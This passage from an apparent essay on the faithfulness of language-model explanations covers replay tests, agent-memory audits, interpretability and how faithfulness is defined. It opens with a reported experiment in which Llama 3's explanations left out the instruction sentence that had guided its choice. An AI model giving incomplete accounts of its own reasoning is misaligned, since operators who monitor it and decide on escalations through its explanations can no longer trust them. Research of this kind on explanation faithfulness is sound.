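Llama 3 gave explanations of this kind in an experiment with film reviews. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either changed nothing or was an instruction to swap the adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the review and select the words that mattered, including any that had guided its selection. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below the −0.69 threshold that indicates encoding.

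The same thing can happen with an agent's memory. Suppose three entries record that Ana recommends paying a refund, that Ben recommends refusing it, and that Ana decides this week. The agent pays, and an explanation includes only Ana's recommendation. Her recommendation can pass both tests, because the agent pays with it alone and refuses without it. To find what is missing, the tester changes the third entry so that Ben decides, reruns the agent and asks for a new explanation. If the new explanation includes Ben's recommendation, the original should have included the entry about who decides.

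### The computation inside the model

Two agents can follow the same refund rule even if one checks for a manager's approval first and the other checks the customer's premium status first. If each agent does both checks inside a single model call, they make the same decision for all 64 subsets of the six original entries. All their keep-only and delete-only scores are therefore the same, although their computations differ.

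Jacovi and Goldberg identify another assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. These agents are counterexamples to it. Jacovi and Goldberg also mention work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to imitate another model's decisions while giving different explanations.

Even a good subset can fail to show how the model computed its answer. Puli and colleagues imagine asking a model who won the X Games ski halfpipe three years after her 2021 debut, and the model correctly answers Eileen Gu. An explanation might consist of the phrases about the halfpipe and the three years. Those phrases wouldn't show whether the model worked out the year 2024 and then recalled the winner.

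To support a claim about the model's computation, researchers have to examine and alter its internal states. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such research should produce falsifiable explanations of the model itself that describe causal mechanisms.

### Should tests define faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, only tests based on different assumptions. They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and critics can nearly always find a counterexample. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for a particular model and task or for a particular group of inputs.

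Degrees of faithfulness are more practical, but different tests measure different things. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports that all its faithfulness scores improved with a model's task performance and, within each model family, with size. Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their sufficiency score and either task performance or size. The results are compatible because the scores measure different properties, but a general statement such as "larger models explain themselves more faithfully" is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* also found that scores based on correlation are highly sensitive to how wordy an explanation is.

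Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so faithfulness is well defined as how well an explanation fits the model. On this view, replays can provide evidence of faithfulness but can't define it. The case of the two refund agents supports them, since agents with identical scores can compute their decisions differently. But a tester who can't inspect a hosted model's internals can't apply their standard.

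Many audits are about the agent's behaviour. Pawar and colleagues point out that operators may use the factors a model names when they monitor it, diagnose errors and decide when to escalate a case. These uses require the explanation to agree with the model's observable behaviour. If a company wants to know which records to correct to stop a refund, it doesn't matter that the two agents compute their decisions differently, because both respond the same way to any change in those records.

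This defence is convincing for claims about how decisions change when the agent's memory changes. It is weaker when an auditor has to establish which of two officials' notes led to a payment. It is also weaker if the agent will soon receive new kinds of records, because agents that behaved identically in the tests might then behave differently.

Auditors also cannot judge faithfulness by whether explanations help people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because they could spot errors by the punctuation, but they would learn nothing about the model's reasoning.
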